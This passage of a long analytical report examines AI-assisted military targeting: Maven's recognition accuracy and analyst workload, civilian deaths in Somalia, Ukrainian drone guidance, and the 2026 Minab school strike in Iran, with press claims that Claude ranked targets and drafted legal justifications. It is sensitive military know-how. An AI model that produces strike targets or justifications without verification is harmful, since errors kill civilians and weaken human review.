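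Developers can sometimes fix this kind of loss in accuracy. Probasco reports that soldiers noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. But someone has to notice the problem first, and the software's confidence score may not reveal it. The Air Force program was right about 25% of the time, though its confidence score was 90%. Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the result, called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data.

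Maven's current accuracy is probably higher than 60% in familiar conditions, since developers have had years to improve it. CSIS says that by all accounts the system's performance has improved dramatically since the 2023 and 2024 exercises, but it gives no new recognition rate. Outsiders have trouble getting one because, as Lawfare notes, Maven is exempt from freedom-of-information requests and its budget is classified.

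### How less accurate software can find more targets

Analysts recognise 84% of objects and the software only 60%. The software is still used because analysts can recognise only what they have time to look at.

Suppose a force has 10,000 hours of video with 1,000 enemy vehicles spread evenly through it, and its analysts have 500 hours to watch it. Without software, they can watch 5% of the video, which contains 50 vehicles. They recognise 84% of these, or 42.

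Now suppose that software scans all the video and marks 600 of the enemy vehicles, along with 5,400 other objects. At five minutes each, the analysts can check all 6,000 marks in the same 500 hours. If they still recognise 84% of the enemy vehicles they check, they confirm 504, twelve times as many as before.

How many mistakes they pass on depends on how well they reject the false marks:

| Share of false marks that analysts accept | Real vehicles confirmed | False targets confirmed | Share of confirmed targets that are false |
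|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 504 | 54 | 10% |
| 5% | 504 | 270 | 35% |
| 20% | 504 | 1,080 | 68% |

The software recognises 60% of the vehicles in every row, so the differences come entirely from the analysts' checking.

### From a recognised object to a strike

A strike can also go wrong after the software has recognised the object correctly. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty monitor Airwars, says that Maven detected a vehicle American observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat, a man in the vehicle, told NPR he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and Barakat lost an arm.

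The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the strike hit civilians, yet the detection would count as a success in a recognition test because there was a vehicle on the road.

Other mistakes happen when someone connects correct information to the wrong place. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which draws on thousands of past incidents, describes a pilot who linked a reported threat to a location where there were civilians and friendly forces. He attacked it and caused casualties among both. Software that correctly recognised every object in the video might not have stopped him.

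But many recognition errors never lead to a strike. An analyst may reject the label, a drone may get a better view from another angle, or a commander may decide the target is not worth attacking. Strikes can therefore have a higher or lower error rate than the software.

The direct way to measure the accuracy of target recognition would be to count the strikes in which software helped find the target, then investigate how many hit the wrong people or objects. The US military may not have the records to do this. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI. Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, a repost of a related article, quotes a US official named Moore as saying that the military had used computer vision to identify possible threats. The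 military later accepted that one strike had "more likely than not" killed two civilians. Without a record of which strikes used the software, the military cannot compare error rates between strikes that used it and strikes that did not.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known evidence of what Maven can do is about speed. The 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which the US Department of War says began in 2020 as a table-top exercise. Participants practise finding and identifying targets, choosing which ones they may lawfully attack, and assigning weapons. They start with simulations and end by firing live rounds at practice targets.

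Probasco reported in August 2024 that the corps, using about 20 people, had matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American military history. Her team based its study on interviews from June 2023 to February 2024 and a visit to one development exercise.

She does not define "performance" or give an error rate for either cell. General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps when the exercises began, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. C4ISRNET reported that soldiers could complete a "target pass" in under a minute. Both measure how fast targets move through the system, and wrong targets can move through it just as fast.

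The two cells also worked in different conditions, since the 2003 cell faced a real enemy while the exercises used practice targets whose locations the organisers could know. The figure of 20 leaves out many of the people who made the software work, as at least 21 companies helped develop it. Even so, a reduction of this size would be remarkable if the two cells did the same work.

Some of the gain in speed need not reduce accuracy. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* quotes Probasco describing the manual process as inefficient and error-prone, from collecting data to matching weapons with targets. Cukor has said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. A system that gathers the data for them could leave far more time for analysis. CSIS argues that Maven speeds up decisions without losing rigour, because people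 can still check the software's labels.

That depends on whether commanders give analysts the time saved or ask them for more targets. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If one person handled each decision, a cell of 20 would have:

20 × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 1.2 minutes per decision

At the same rate, 2,000 people would have two hours each. The Army's goal would use up nearly all the time the software saves. GZERO Media (2026), citing Manson, says the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards, and that people are losing the ability to cross-check its work. With the same staff, a fivefold increase leaves a fifth as much time per target. The organisers of the Scarlet Dragon exercises already control the targets, so they could plant known errors to test how having less time affects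 accuracy.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after Maven arrived

Supporters have argued that better recognition would protect civilians. Somalia is an early place to look for that effect. Manson reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, a base there used by US special forces. By then, American forces had been attacking al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group, for more than a decade.

In November 2026 Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. Airwars collects reports of strikes from local and international media, official statements and other sources. Bot Mutiny gives the results:

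| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On this calculation, 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike.

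The evidence that individual strikes became more likely to hurt civilians is weaker. If 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and 31 of the 153 later ones hurt civilians, which fits the published proportions, the rate rose from 14% to 20%. That six-point rise could easily be chance, because its 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way.

Other changes around the same time could also explain the figures. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened rules that had required commanders to have near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and used more private contractors.

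US strikes were rising before Maven could have had much effect. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Maven reached Somalia only in the second-last month of Trump's first year. An investigation summarised in Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* linked civilian casualties to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much harm they may accept.

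Shabibi's "before" period includes months under both the stricter and the looser rules. Comparing only its months after the rule change with the two years after Maven's arrival would remove some of the effect of the rules, but it would leave very few months before Maven.

The counts are also uncertain. *Appendix A* (2023), part of a study of American strikes in Somalia, found that US Africa Command had claimed 245 of the 329 likely strikes in Airwars' data, or about three-quarters. A news report archived by News Sniffer describes a UN analysis of 74 airstrikes between January 2016 and October 2017, which covers nearly all of Shabibi's earlier period. The UN classed only 14 of the strikes as "US supported" and blamed Kenyan forces for 42 of the 57 civilian casualties. If Airwars attributed some Kenyan strikes to the United States, American strikes killed fewer civilians before Maven than the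 table shows, and the real increase was larger. Alternatively, the UN may have missed American strikes that Airwars found.

Airwars' totals have also changed over time. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported an Airwars minimum of 71 civilians killed since 2007. The minimum for Shabibi's four years alone is 104, so Airwars must have added or reclassified cases.

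Africa Command's official count is far lower than Airwars' minimum of 79 civilian deaths. By early 2020 the command had admitted killing two civilians in April 2018 and two in February 2019, according to TRT World's *US admits to killing civilians during air strike in Somalia*. Even if Airwars' minimum were twice the true number, the command would have acknowledged only about one death in ten.

Asked about the study, Palantir said Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The article carried no response from the Pentagon. Cukor had similarly told contractors he was recruiting that more precise information would help people make better decisions in battle. Others involved pointed out that American forces already made mistakes without AI. These arguments are reasonable, and a model that spots a child near a target could save that child's life. But neither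 Palantir nor the Pentagon has published a comparison showing fewer civilian deaths per strike. Manson told NPR (2026) that people had assured her the system's errors could be controlled rather well, a claim she thought needed continual testing.

Shabibi claims only that he found no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The data support this, but they cannot show that Maven caused the increase, partly because nobody outside the military knows which strikes used it. If Maven did contribute, it may have done so mainly by supplying more targets, as Lavender probably did in Gaza. Colin Carroll, who was in charge of integrating Maven, described Somalia to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. This suggests the military was trying out its new software where mistakes would attract less attention.

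### Ukrainian drones and jamming

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States used Maven to find Russian equipment and sent the locations to Ukraine as "points of interest". The algorithms had trouble there too, with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off, but Manson says they improved during this work. In one case, the Ukrainians hit a mobile missile launcher 18 minutes after the Americans reported it.

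Ukraine's own small attack drones use automation to reach a target after losing their radio link. The operator of a first-person-view drone steers using video that the drone sends by radio. Russian jammers can cut that link, and trees or buildings may block it as the drone descends towards its target. With terminal guidance, the operator marks the target while the link still works. A computer on the drone then tracks the target from frame to frame and steers the drone into it.

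This is easier than what Maven does. The operator has already decided that the object is a Russian vehicle, so the computer only has to keep following it. It can still fail if smoke hides the target or a similar vehicle passes in front.

An invented example shows why such software can be worth using even if it steers less well than a person. Suppose the radio link survives to the end of 40% of flights, and the operator hits the target in 70% of those. Without automation, drones hit on 28% of all flights. If software can hit the target in 60% of the flights that lose their link, it adds:

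0.60 × 0.60 = 36%

The total more than doubles, to 64%, because the software takes over when the operator can no longer steer. A battery crew choosing between manual and automatic fire faces a harder comparison, because the crew could still make the decision itself.

Finding targets automatically is less reliable. Ihor Matviyuk, director of Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and operates them at the front, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is based on direct experience rather than a published test, and it does not cover how often the software marks something harmless as a target.

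Aero Center and the other Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times leave the final decision to strike to an operator. Matviyuk said this was to avoid hitting civilians. When jamming is likely, however, the operator may have to decide when marking the target. A drone flying at 25 metres a second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds, and if the link fails during that time, the operator cannot call off the strike. A civilian could still walk into the area in those seconds, but the delay is much shorter than in Gaza, where hours could pass between an alert that a man was home and the bombing of his house.

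Ukrainian operators also have a better chance of learning when not to rely on the software. They see the video until the link fails, and another drone may film the impact. If the software keeps losing track of vehicles in shadow, they can find out within days and stop using it in those conditions. An analyst who approves a location on a map may never learn what was there. But aerial video reveals a miss more readily than a wrong identification, because it can show that a drone destroyed a van without showing who was inside.

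Matviyuk wants drones to need less human control over time. He thinks autonomous targeting already works in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". The base rate, meaning the share of vehicles that are military, would also be high there, since nearly every vehicle in an attacking armoured column is military. It could be far lower on a road behind the front.

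## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 Iran war and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The school had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and American planners apparently still listed it as a military site. The dispute is over whether planners relied on software to catch this old mistake, and whether they had the time and staff to catch it themselves. Nobody has reported that Maven's recognition software mislabelled the school, so the accuracy rates measured on drone video have little bearing on this case.

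### The number of targets

The Pentagon announced on 2 March that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury* reported. Later totals came from US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* reported CENTCOM's total for roughly the first 100 hours, and Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026) reported the total for 1 April. CENTCOM published the others in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), its fact sheet for the first 29 days and its fact sheet of 6 April.

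| Time since the start | Targets struck | Average per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| About 4 days | Close to 2,000 | 330 |
| 13 days | About 6,000 | 440 |
| 29 days (28 March) | More than 11,000 | 310 |
| 33 days (1 April) | More than 12,300 | 325 |
| 38 days (6 April) | More than 13,000 | 140 |

CENTCOM rounded these totals, so the daily averages are rough. Some published counts differ only because writers attached a total to the wrong day. O'Connor (2026) puts 13,000 targets at the one-month mark, about nine days too early, in a Newsweek analysis of 26 November, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day was much more unusual than the campaign as a whole, which averaged about 340 targets a day over its 38 days, fewer than the 429 a day that Israel struck in the first 35 days of the Gaza war.

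According to Gulf News, the target count includes individual missile batteries, radar arrays and bunkers, so one base could account for several targets.

The rate of strikes does not show how long anyone spent checking each target. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 8 April that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were "dynamic", meaning that they emerged during the fighting and American forces attacked them at once, LatestLY reported. Planners could have examined many of the remaining targets months or years before the war.

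In an interview that Democracy Now! replayed, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made the boldest claim about planning time. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war took 50 to 100 people six months. In 2026, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. On those figures, the labour per target fell by a factor of at least 1,200, and someone working 12 hours a day would have had five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his own company's product. He gave no error rate and did not say whether the work included checking that each site was still military.

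### What Maven and Claude reportedly did

Officials have confirmed that AI helped but have said little about how. In March the Defense Department acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data in seconds, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds, a remark that Air Force officer Patricia Brennan cites in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*.

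The details about Claude, Anthropic's language model, come from the press. The Washington Post reported in March that the Pentagon used Claude and Maven to plan the attacks, and that Maven identified potential targets and gave their locations. Military Times wrote that the software produced hundreds of sets of coordinates in the first 24 hours. It added that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, but it named no source for either claim.

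Other accounts give Claude a smaller role. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published by the news site Semafor, says that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that language models were far from able to make targeting decisions. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by an international relations scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, classes Claude as decision support and says that people ultimately decide. People could still have the final decision if Claude ranked the targets, but a planner with little time will start at the top of the list, so the ranking can influence which sites a force attacks first.

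In the most formal statement from an official, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told a federal court under oath in June that Maven workflows had enabled American forces to use more than 2,000 munitions on 2,000 targets within 96 hours. *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026) reports that he credited the gain in efficiency to a different model, a government version of Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. The total agrees with CENTCOM's count for the first 100 hours.

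Stanley was defending xAI in a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power its data centre, so he had reason to stress Grok's importance. IBTimes UK's *US Reportedly Dropped '2,000 Munitions at 2,000 Distinct Targets' in Iran* notes that he did not say what Grok did. It may have ranked targets, handled logistics or processed intelligence for others to use. Maven can work with more than one model, so his statement does not refute the reports about Claude, even though the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic by then. Military officials declined to say whether anyone used Claude in planning the attack on the school.

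Manson told Democracy Now! that the first day's 1,000 targets were not "exclusively down to AI". Some of the benefits of speed were also unrelated to choosing targets. Brennan cites the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI had cut the time needed to get intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A warning that arrives half an hour late may be useless to a pilot, so faster delivery can protect lives without reducing anyone's review of a target.

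### How a school remained on a target list

The most detailed account of the strike is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation from September. It relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry. Their account, earlier press reports and satellite images suggest the following sequence:

1. The school building stood inside the perimeter of a Revolutionary Guard compound until someone built a wall between them. Amnesty International dated the wall to between 2013 and 2016 from satellite images, according to Military Times.
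2. By 2017 the school appears to have had its own entrances as well. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.
3. In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and logged them. The analyst's system had no connection to the main military database that informs targeting.
4. The main database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. CNN's sources said that CENTCOM created the coordinates for the strike from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).
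5. In the days before the war, the site went into Maven with other potential targets and became one of those recommended for the first day.
6. Two Tomahawks hit the school building and its grounds on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran.

Information about the school was public. The school had a website and social media accounts, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

Albergotti describes the checks that a planned target should normally pass. CENTCOM maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they see an anomaly, they can request that computer vision software compare satellite images pixel by pixel. Former officials told Albergotti that this was common practice, but they did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab. A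 reviewer who saw only a current photograph and a database entry might have had little reason to request one.

The Minab school was close to a base, so it could have been hit by a missile that missed the base or by one that struck the coordinates planners had given it. Ihor Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Military Times that it was "almost definitely" the second. He had no inside knowledge, but his judgement agrees with CNN's report and with the officials in the inquiry. If they are right, better missile guidance would not have prevented the deaths.

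### The death toll

Within days of the strike, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said it had killed 150 students. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, could not confirm the number. Military Times gave a higher early total of at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials, and Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) said Iranian claims ranged from 168 to 180.

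In early April the prosecutor in Minab announced a final toll of 156. DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, gives the prosecutor's breakdown: 120 students, 26 teachers, a teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Its count of children could be slightly higher because it includes some who were not students.

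Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News in March that all the figures came from the Iranian regime, and asked why a girls' school would have had 65 boys in it. The prosecutor's list contains 73 boys and 47 girls, so the usual description of it as a girls' school is misleading. The prosecutor is also an Iranian official, and the American government has not confirmed any number, but his total is lower than the earlier Iranian claims, which makes deliberate inflation somewhat less likely.

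### The Pentagon's inquiry and Congress

The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Trump at first suggested that Iran had done it. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that weapons analysts then identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. On 14 July Trump told Fox News that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

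In March CENTCOM appointed a general from outside the command to investigate the strike. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to share the truth "when we have it". KABC-AM reported in June that the inquiry was in its final stages (*Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*).

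By October, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months. Hegseth's advisers planned to hold the report until after the 3 November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing and that there were "no updates". On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

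On 12 March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether Maven or other AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it. In October more than 70 Democrats were still asking Hegseth about civilian deaths in Iran, including those at Minab. The Pentagon has published no answer about the role of AI.

Both chambers have tried to force disclosure through the annual defence bill. The House version would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could postpone that deadline by continuing to describe the investigation as unfinished, and the committee would not have to publish the report.

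The UN fact-finding mission on Iran was the first to report its findings. It said in September that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this went beyond negligence. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strikes on Minab and on the town of Lamerd, where 22 people died, were war crimes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House replied that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The UN's point about verification would apply whether software or a person had made the original mistake, because the attacking force has the duty to check.

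### Whether the software made the mistake

The evidence that software misidentified the building is very weak. The building was already in a database, with a known location and a classification that people had given it. Albergotti says military AI is used mostly to find unknown or moving targets. Palantir told Bloomberg there was no evidence that its software was at fault. The company has an interest in saying so, but no official has publicly contradicted it.

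Software can still contribute to an error it did not originate. Maven recommended the site for the first day, which may have given an old entry more credibility than it deserved. If a language model also drafted a legal justification, it would probably have worked from the same entry. A lawyer would then have had two documents describing a naval facility, neither of which was independent evidence of what stood there. Nobody has reported that this happened at Minab, but the same double counting made a silent IFF set look like confirmation of a missile symbol in 2003.

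The officials in the inquiry said some people at CENTCOM expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it was not clear why. Palantir said it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said the government was mainly responsible for the data, but that users often come to understand such tools in ways that differ from the contract.

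If the officials are right, people trusted Maven too much, relying on it to flag old sources when it may not have had that function. This was also an error of omission, because people were less likely to check for themselves when they saw no warning. The *Gettysburg*'s watch had made a similar mistake when it treated a blank IFF display as information. Training people to doubt Maven's recommendations in general might not help much here. They needed to know that the system did not check the age of its sources.

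Palantir added such a check after the strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven could now re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for factors that should disqualify it. The feature had already found some anomalies. This suggests that the earlier version either lacked the function or performed it poorly.

### Old data, little time and few reviewers

Outdated human-made data is the best-supported of the three explanations. The satellite images are public, CNN's sources and the officials Bloomberg cited agree that the intelligence was outdated, and nobody has offered a different reason for the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that the school would not have stayed on the list if the DIA's entry had been correct.

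An outdated entry explains how the school got onto the list, but several people should have looked at it afterwards. The officials gave two reasons why nobody caught the mistake.

The first was time, because the administration wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which shortened the period for finalising targets. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare a target list and assess how each entry served the operation's aims. Much of that work now took several minutes in Maven. Verifying the intelligence is a separate task and may have taken as long as before, but the officials' account suggests that CENTCOM did not use the hours it saved to examine the Minab site more closely.

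The second was staff. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration built up teams that map the civilians around a target and look for ways to attack it that put them at less risk. Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge said that staffing across several teams fell by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that CENTCOM's own team went from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site, although such reviews had become routine, if not mandatory. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision to leave the remaining staff out of planning.

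A rough calculation shows what the cut could mean for the first day's list. Suppose the CENTCOM team had two days to look at 1,000 targets, working 12 hours a day:

10 people × 24 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes per target

1 person × 24 hours × 60 minutes ÷ 1,000 = 1.4 minutes per target

Fourteen minutes might be enough to search for a compound's name and compare two satellite images, but a minute and a half probably is not. The team could have given less attention to a radar on a bare hill than to a building in a town. It could also have started months earlier if commanders had involved it. The officials Bloomberg cited said it was unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about Minab, though a search for nearby civilians is the step most likely to find a school with its own website.

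Speed cannot be the whole explanation either. The target record had been wrong for about a decade, and for most of that time the United States was not at war with Iran and analysts had no such deadline. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but nobody corrected the record. The rush of February 2026 removed some of the last chances to find an error that the intelligence agencies had already failed to fix.

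These explanations are compatible, and the officials described an accumulation of small decisions. On the evidence so far, people made the original error by failing to update the database. Reliance on Maven, a shortage of time and the loss of specialist staff probably kept anyone from catching the error before the launch. How much each contributed is still uncertain.

### Whether AI could have caught it

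Former officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame for the deaths, and that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software can compare thousands of old and new images and search public websites for every site on a list. These checks might have found the new wall or the school's name. Critics had blamed AI for the strike before they knew how it happened, and the former officials have the stronger argument on that point.

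The former officials' claim that AI might have prevented the strike is plausible but harder to establish. Most of the sources were unnamed, and they spoke six months before officials from the inquiry described an over-reliance on Maven. Jack Shanahan, Maven's founding director, who spoke on the record, also warned that people might become too dependent on machine outputs and short-circuit "critical human review". Palantir's new feature has found anomalies, which supports the former officials' claim, but nobody has published how many it found or missed. Shabibi's study of Somalia found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm, which is a reason not to assume that a useful capability will lead to fewer deaths.

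The 2019 note weakens their case more. Someone had already detected the change, so detection alone was not enough. A software alert would still have had to reach a person with the authority and time to correct the entry.

Larry Lewis, the analyst who argued for "tactical patience", gave the main reply to the former officials. He told O'Connor that civilian deaths in his experience "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI which merely copies current tasks can speed up that kind of error. As a hypothetical example, if one in 1,000 sites on a target list had passed into civilian use without anyone updating the record, a campaign that attacked 900 listed sites would hit about one civilian site by mistake. If software let the force attack 9,000, it would hit about nine, even though the list was just as accurate.

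Now suppose the force also has software that finds 90% of the stale entries. The expected number of mistaken strikes falls from nine back to about one, provided people act on the warnings. If the software wrongly flags 5% of the valid targets, it will produce about 450 false warnings and eight correct ones. Investigating these warnings at half an hour each would take about 230 hours, compared with 4,500 hours to check all 9,000 targets.

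So the former officials and Lewis could both be right. AI could make a fast campaign as safe as a slow one, but only if the force uses it to check targets as well as produce them. Reviewers would also have to keep investigating warnings when more than 50 were false for every real one.

An incident involving a Chinese ship suggests that AI is not always safer than human judgment. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that an AI system with access to intercepted signals and public data led analysts to believe, mistakenly, that a Chinese commercial vessel was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Wattan News Agency's Arabic summary of O'Connor's article, which cites CNN, says that the error became clear only after the United States had moved forces to compel an inspection of the ship. The software's analysis seems to have produced this error, whereas at Minab software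 apparently passed on a mistake that people had made.

### Records that could settle the dispute

On the *Vincennes*, tapes allowed investigators to compare what the machine had measured with what the crew reported. The equivalent for Minab would be the logs from Maven and from the intelligence databases. The three explanations predict different things about them:

| Explanation | Records needed | What would support it |
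|---|---|---|
| Software error | The site's original database entry, and what Maven did with it | The entry was correct or contained a warning, and the software changed, hid or overrode it |
| Stale human-made data | The entry's editing history, and the route the 2019 note took | The entry was already wrong when it reached Maven, and no correction was attached |
| Too little time or staff | Times when each reviewer opened and closed the file, and the images they viewed | Reviewers skipped a normal check or spent much less time on it than in earlier operations |

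Over-reliance on Maven would be harder to detect, since a reviewer who trusts the software and one who is in a hurry may both close a file after ten seconds. Messages, training materials and interviews could show whether people believed the system had checked the data. Investigators could also check whether the same reviewers skipped the images on days with a lighter workload, which would suggest that haste was not the reason.

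The Minab strike alone cannot show how common stale entries were in the target database. The Pentagon could run the first day's whole target list through Palantir's new feature and have people investigate the results. Finding 30 other stale entries would suggest a general weakness in the database, while finding none would suggest that Minab was a rare failure. The list of targets that reviewers rejected before the war would be just as useful, because it would show how often the ordinary checks worked.

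### Speed and strategic results

Nine months into the war, O'Connor found little sign that the speed of the opening strikes had brought a lasting victory. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Admiral Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House in July that the list of designated targets was mostly exhausted. He had also said his forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days. Both statements can be true if the objective was to damage Iran's forces, but then achieving it did not end the war.

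Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that targeting systems help a force produce and attack as many targets as possible, but do not address whether more strikes will bring success. He also thought that reviewers had too little time to make sure each target was legitimate, and that a design flaw could have outsized effects when software combined so much of the intelligence.

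Feldstein's strategic criticism does not show that the targets were wrong, because a force can attack 13,000 lawful targets accurately and still fail to make its enemy surrender. But if commanders measure progress by the number of strikes, they have a reason to keep adding targets after the clearest ones are gone, and more of those targets could be wrong. In Gaza, officers reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold on days when they had too few names. Nobody has reported that CENTCOM did anything similar when its list ran low.

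According to Wattan's summary, Joseph Chapa, an applied ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, said in the same article that armed forces adopt these systems to make decisions faster but have to slow down to verify the results. Brennan likewise wants analysts to know when to question a recommendation, which takes time as well as training.

Lewis thought that checking the result afterwards mattered more than whether a person or a machine made the decision. A force that does not investigate its strikes cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. He added that armed forces rarely ask developers for features that would prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

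## Rules and testing meant to keep delegation within proven reliability

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomy in weapons, probably did not require anyone to test Maven before it recommended the Minab school as a target. The directive applies to weapon systems, and Maven proposes targets but does not attack them. For the weapons it covers, the directive requires realistic tests and an understandable console, but it sets no maximum error rate.

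### Human judgment without a definition

The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "operating state", but not this phrase. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the 2023 revision kept the phrase from the 2012 version and left it ambiguous.

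The phrase does not require a person to approve every shot. The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can select and attack targets on their own once activated. A commander may therefore exercise judgment by deciding where to activate the weapon and for how long. Michael Horowitz, one of the two researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiment, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the revision came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

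Some flexibility in the human role makes sense, because a crew with a minute to stop a missile cannot deliberate as long as a planner with two weeks. But an official who wants to approve a weapon can call almost any human role "appropriate". Hawley similarly found that officials were satisfied with "a warm body" at the Patriot console.

The rules on displays are easier to check. The console must clearly show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform automatically. A Patriot console that met this rule might have warned the tactical director in the Hornet case that a launcher would fire as soon as it was ready. The console must also give clear feedback on the system's status, which the *Gettysburg*'s crew lacked when their IFF was failing.

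### Testing without a pass mark

The directive's testing rules come close to requiring validated reliability. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. If they change the software after the first operational tests, they must check that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment that call for new tests. A war like that of 2003 would be such a change for a Patriot battery prepared for mass missile attack.

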